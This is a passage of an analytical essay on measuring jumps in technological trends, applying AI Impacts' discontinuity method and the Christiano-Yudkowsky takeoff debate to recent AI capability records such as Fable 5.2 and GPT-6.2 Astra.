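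The larger figure is somewhat less certain because it compares the 174, calculated after the Bayesian revision, with a line based on scores from before it. If the older models' scores have since risen by two points, as Fable 5.1's did during the autumn, the line should be two points higher and the lead falls to about three and a half months.

Some evidence suggests that the pace has increased. The record rose by 11.5 points from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, or about 27 points a year, nearly twice the earlier rate. Two successive records were above the line. But this slope ratio, like Anthropic's, is weak because it covers a short period, and the last score has a large effect on it. Bogaart and colleagues raised the possibility that AI is speeding up AI research, but added that the score is "just one data point".

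GPT-6.2 Astra followed within days. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, says the two models top the index. To be in the top two, GPT-6.2 Astra must have scored at least about 169, the older Astra's score. The trend value for 17 November is 168, so GPT-6.2 Astra is on or above the trend line, which fits either explanation. Hong also gave both models real tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

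The next few records should distinguish between three possibilities. If Fable 5.2 was a one-time jump and progress continues from there at 14 points a year, the record should be around 181 in May 2027. If progress continues at its pace since June, the record should be around 188. If progress slows until the earlier trend line reaches the record, as happened after Mythos Preview, the record will be near 175, hardly changed in six months.

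## What a jump in years can and cannot show

A jump in years measures only how early a record came. People often use it to draw conclusions about surprise, importance or causes, which usually need other evidence. For example, Claude Fable 5.2's jump of two to four months is much smaller than the *Great Eastern*'s four centuries, but that alone doesn't show it was trivial.

### Small jumps in fast fields

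A small jump is easy to mistake for gradual change. If a metric doubles every T years, a jump of J years puts the new record above the trend by a factor of

2^(J/T)

so the same jump can be negligible in one field and enormous in another. Before the printing press, book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years. The length of task that AI systems can complete grows much faster. If five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index still match one doubling of the time horizon, then at 14 points a year the time horizon doubles about every 4.3 months.

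| Jump size | Books, doubling every 104 years | Time horizon, doubling every 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% above trend | 1.6 times the trend |
| 1 year | 0.7% above trend | 7 times the trend |
| 10 years | 7% above trend | 270 million times the trend |

Nobody would notice a one-year jump in book production, but a one-year jump in time horizon would mean that a model expected to manage two-hour tasks could manage fourteen-hour ones. A ten-year jump is almost impossible in a field that moves this fast, so the lack of one is very weak evidence that change is gradual in any ordinary sense.

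Progress that keeps speeding up may never produce a large jump either. In a September 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano described AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubling it again after perhaps six months, and again after three more. Suppose a metric that used to double every year now doubles in six months, then in three months, then in six weeks. Each doubling equals one year of the earlier progress, so the jumps are 6, 9 and 10½ months. No later jump can reach a full year, even though the metric would pass every finite level within a year of the speed-up if the intervals kept halving. AI Impacts says such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity but could look much like one to the people living through it.

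Yudkowsky also objects that an outcome can change abruptly while the metric behind it barely moves. His example in the debate was a nuclear chain reaction, in which the multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Over ten thousand rounds, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size, while one with a factor of 1.001, only 0.2% higher, grows about 22,000-fold.

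Astral Codex Ten illustrates the same idea with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The year its IQ goes from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society. Both years are on the exponential trend, so the jump is zero each time.

Christiano's answer was to measure the ability that matters. A week later, in a second conversation with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who also forecasts AI progress, he proposed testing how well AI systems can advance AI research without human help. He expected them to improve gradually at this too. He had argued in the first debate that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system that existed years earlier would have been able to do it in a month.

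Yudkowsky agreed that there would be earlier systems but not that they would come years earlier. He pointed out that one hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost could. The existence of a slightly weaker system is therefore little evidence about warning time. Estimating warning time requires both the rate of progress and the level at which the consequences change, neither of which is included in the size of a jump.

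### What people could have foreseen

Often nobody made a forecast before a jump, so a jump of several centuries does not show that a forecast was wrong by several centuries. Korzekwa (*Description vs simulated prediction*, 2020) distinguishes describing how a technology progressed from working out how well someone at the time could have predicted it. Both tasks usually require the same calculation, but he gives three cases in which they don't.

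The Atlantic crossing is one example. When aeroplanes arrived, the past improvement of steamships could have been either linear or exponential. Later voyages showed that the trend was linear, and on that basis Korzekwa says ships would have needed about 500 years to match the first non-stop flight (AI Impacts' list gives a jump of 351 years). A forecaster who had reasonably chosen an exponential curve before the flight would have been off by far fewer years.

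Another problem is that perhaps nobody had the data at the time. Researchers can now combine records of buildings and bridges from all over the world, which a medieval builder could not do. Secrecy makes this worse, and Korzekwa thinks it plausible that in 1945 nobody knew the state of both the American and the German nuclear weapons programmes.

His last case is the second transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1866. AI Impacts calculates that it was a jump of 1,335 years in the speed of sending a short message, on top of the 2,085-year jump from the first cable in 1858. But the first cable worked very badly, taking 16 hours to send a 98-word message and failing after about a month. The second performed about as well as other good cables of its day. Someone who knew about telegraphs would have asked when a company would pay for another attempt and get a normal cable working, and extending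 a line through the earlier crossing speeds would have been little help in answering that.

Korzekwa and his colleagues concentrated on description because it doesn't require guessing what an imaginary forecaster would have thought. It also makes technologies easier to compare and gives later researchers something to test forecasting methods on. These are good reasons, but description alone doesn't show whether a jump was surprising. Farmer and Lafond's test on technology costs comes closer to showing this, because they made each forecast using only data available at the time.

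### Choosing the trend afterwards

Yudkowsky doubts that a smooth trend found after the event shows much. He argues that some graph surely "makes nuclear weapons also look like business as usual", such as a graph of the destruction they caused divided by the whole weapons industry's spending.

An analyst who has many measures to choose from can make almost any event seem predictable by reporting only one that looks smooth. Suppose a new system is far off trend on most measures, but each of twenty independent measures has a 10% chance of looking smooth anyway. The chance that at least one looks smooth is 88%.

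Christiano replied that people had chosen the important trends in advance, as he had with his Go graph. He also said that he and others had looked at every historical example they could find rather than picking the smooth ones. AI Impacts' selection of cases supports him here, because its researchers looked for jumps and so probably overstated how common they are. That selection doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's objection, since a researcher can choose a technology fairly and still choose its metric badly.

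Extrapolating a trend often works better than assuming it must be about to end. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how the United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates in several countries would level off, but they kept falling. Forecasters made the same mistake with the growth of solar power. Both cases were chosen because the trend continued, so they don't show how often that happens. But even If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, which accompanies a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, accepts that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two.

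According to the page, nobody knows what a given height on the line will mean in practice. Its example is perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Nobody can calculate in advance how well a model with a given perplexity will play chess.

People had already argued about this over GPT-3. Astral Codex Ten reports that Matthew Barnett, a commenter, found that successive GPT models had mostly continued the existing trend in perplexity on a standard collection of text. The writer Gwern replied that the trend gave no indication of what the model would be able to do. Gwern argued that nobody could have known from the scores alone that a model scoring 0.80 on a closely related measure would be useful while one scoring 0.90 would be largely useless. Yudkowsky called the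 argument from perplexity a "shell game", because it showed that progress was smooth on one measure and then assumed the same for abilities with no known connection to that measure.

Christiano offered to extrapolate something else, such as how much people pay for AI, which jobs it does or its score on any existing benchmark. He doubted that there was a real disagreement to test if Yudkowsky could not name any measure. That is a fair reply for anything with a history of measurements, but an ability that nobody has measured yet has no earlier rate of progress from which to calculate a jump.

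They eventually bet on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano, who recorded the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave this an 8% chance in early 2022, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the 2025 contest's six problems, just enough for gold.

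Yudkowsky had given the outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. That is a modest change after years of argument, and it is evidence about their forecasting more than about jumps. Epoch AI points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. With different problems, the same models might easily have missed gold or shown a new ability.

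### Nuclear weapons and importance

Large jumps can have small effects. The steamship *Great Eastern*, for example, was a large jump in ship size but failed commercially. Important advances can also happen without a large jump in an obvious metric. AI Impacts found that penicillin did not cause a ten-year jump in the decline of syphilis deaths in the United States, although treating syphilis was one of its main uses.

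Nuclear weapons are the best test of whether a large jump in years means a large effect, because their jump is enormous and few people would call them unimportant. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump in energy per weight at about 7,000 years, and at more than 3,000 years on the other trends it tried. AI Impacts' estimates of the cost of that energy, shown in the table with older prices converted to 2014 dollars, look very different.

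| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bombs, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, including development costs | $111,000 |
| Nuclear weapons planned by the US in 2013 | $400 |

On these figures, an early nuclear bomb cost about 1.6 times as much as TNT with the same explosive power, and over ten times as much once the cost of the Manhattan Project is included. Nuclear explosives may have become much cheaper later, but the $400 estimate is very rough. It assumes that 3,000 planned weapons would each have the power of 50,000 tons of TNT. Some of those weapons may also have been refurbished old ones.

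AI Impacts couldn't calculate a jump in cost-effectiveness for nuclear weapons because it had no long series of earlier prices. It also considers its comparison of nuclear bombs with ordinary explosives weak, because the nuclear prices cover the whole weapon and the explosives prices cover only the material. This makes conventional bombs look cheaper than they were.

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, similarly estimated that an early bomb cost about $25 million and the equivalent TNT $21 million. But she pointed out that planes and crews seem to have cost much more than the bombs they carried. If a bomber carries 10 tons, delivering 20,000 tons of TNT takes 2,000 flights, whereas an early nuclear bomb needed one. The cost of attacking a city may therefore have fallen abruptly even though the cost of the explosive did not.

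AI Impacts classifies energy per weight as a feature rather than a measure of overall performance. Its "value proxies", such as the price of books and the cost-effectiveness of explosives, account for costs as well as performance, so they approximate the overall worth of the result. Even a value proxy may not closely match what people want. Grace would have preferred to measure destruction per dollar, or better still the effect on the chance of winning the war, but did not try because even energy per dollar had been hard to find.

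She guessed that progress is smoother on metrics closer to what people care about. People search harder for improvements in such metrics and usually find plenty of small ones. They may also start projects as soon as they become worthwhile. Suppose a project would bring benefits worth $100, and its cost falls by 10% a year. People will start it in the first year that the cost drops below $100, when it is still at least $90. The benefits then exceed the cost by at most about 11%, so starting the project brings only a small net gain.

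Nuclear weapons don't fit this second explanation. Grace notes that a few years before countries built them, even physicists generally didn't think they were possible. Nobody had considered the project and rejected it as too expensive. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that people seem to have discovered nuclear weapons after they were worth building. Such a late discovery could make even a value metric jump, but AI Impacts studied too few value metrics to show how often that happens.

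To check whether a jump matters, AI Impacts suggests looking for a jump in an older, broader metric. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, which was infinitely many years of progress in aeroplane width, but that jump was not very important. If an AI suddenly gained an ability that could transform the economy, AI Impacts would expect a jump in something people already measure, such as how well AI turns resources into profit.

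Yudkowsky objects that the broad economic measures used in this check can respond too late. He thinks regulation and slow adoption would hold back the economic benefits of AI, and world output would stay on trend until an AI became powerful enough to get around those obstacles. If he is right, a jump in a broad metric would still be good evidence that an AI advance was important, but the absence of a jump would be little reassurance.

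### Spending and technique

A record can also jump without any new technique if someone spends far more money. One commenter on Sempere's study of fifty technologies argued that GPT-3 was a jump in investment, if it was a jump at all, because OpenAI had simply paid for a much larger model.

The same commenter worked out how large a jump in investment could be. Suppose a government had secretly spent $1 trillion on an AI project while the largest known projects cost about $100 million. That is 10,000 times as much, or about 13.3 doublings. OpenAI had estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling roughly every 3.4 months. At that pace, 13.3 doublings take about 45 months, so even this project would be slightly under four years ahead of the trend.

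The commenter took this as evidence that a large jump in AI investment was unlikely. But the figure is small mainly because the trend was so steep. If computing power had been doubling every year, the same project would have been about 13 years ahead of the trend, enough to count as a discontinuity. The calculation also measures only the resources put in, not how capable the resulting system would be.

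Another commenter replied that several of AI Impacts' historical discontinuities also came from sudden increases in spending. A third said that whether GPT-3 was a jump should depend on how far it moved the record, regardless of how its developers had expected performance to improve with size. Both are right about the measure, which counts a jump the same way whatever caused it, so finding the cause takes a separate analysis.

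One way to do this is to plot performance against spending instead of time. In the first debate, Christiano said he would measure progress in Go by how fast Elo ratings rose with either time or spending. Suppose a test score rises by 10 points whenever spending doubles, and spending has been doubling every year. A laboratory then increases its spending sixteenfold in one year. The four doublings add 40 points, which would have taken four years at the earlier rate, so the jump is three years. On a graph of score against spending, the new result is on the old line.

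The cause of a jump matters for predicting what comes next. Another 10,000-fold increase after the imagined $1 trillion project would cost far more than the world produces in a year, so that kind of jump couldn't happen twice in a row. A better technique might keep producing gains, and competitors might copy it cheaply. Yudkowsky disagreed with Christiano's view that heavy investment makes jumps rare. He thought that even in an industry worth trillions, a company could put a billion dollars into a neglected approach before anyone else had spent a tenth of that on it.

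Some jumps have neither cause. The jump from the 1919 Atlantic flight, for example, depended on range. Nuclear weapons did involve a scientific discovery, but AI Impacts thinks the size of their jump came from the huge difference between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei. People often attribute it instead to the chain reaction, which needs a minimum amount of material to work. If AI Impacts is right, the 7,000-year jump is a poor measure of how clever the invention was.

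### Who can see the trend

Another commenter on Sempere's study thought the distinction between smooth and abrupt progress was nearly useless for judging risk, because with enough old records and hindsight, people can show that almost anything was continuous. The number of coronavirus cases followed a smooth curve, but the pandemic took most people by surprise. If a few researchers watch a number rise for years without knowing what it will lead to, their graph doesn't help anyone else prepare.

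The commenter proposed asking whether a change was abrupt relative to other large groups and how they made decisions. For example, did large ships progress smoothly from the Aztecs' point of view? European shipbuilders had improved their ships over centuries, but the Aztecs encountered all those improvements at once.

Sempere replied that the study had not explained jumps away like this. Radar improved through several versions during the Second World War, but Sempere still counted it as a discontinuity because heavy state funding made progress so fast. Radar also met the commenter's own test, since it affected German decisions by making German submarines much less effective. If the study had wrongly classified some abrupt changes as smooth, its count of 12 big discontinuities among 50 technologies would be a minimum.

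This is a good defence of Sempere's estimate of how common jumps are, but people outside a project may still get little warning of one. German commanders could not follow British radar from one version to the next as its engineers did. The same problem arises with AI systems that a company tests privately or, like Claude Mythos Preview, releases only to selected partners. To estimate how much warning a government had, an analyst needs to know when evidence of progress reached that government and whether anyone there understood what it meant.
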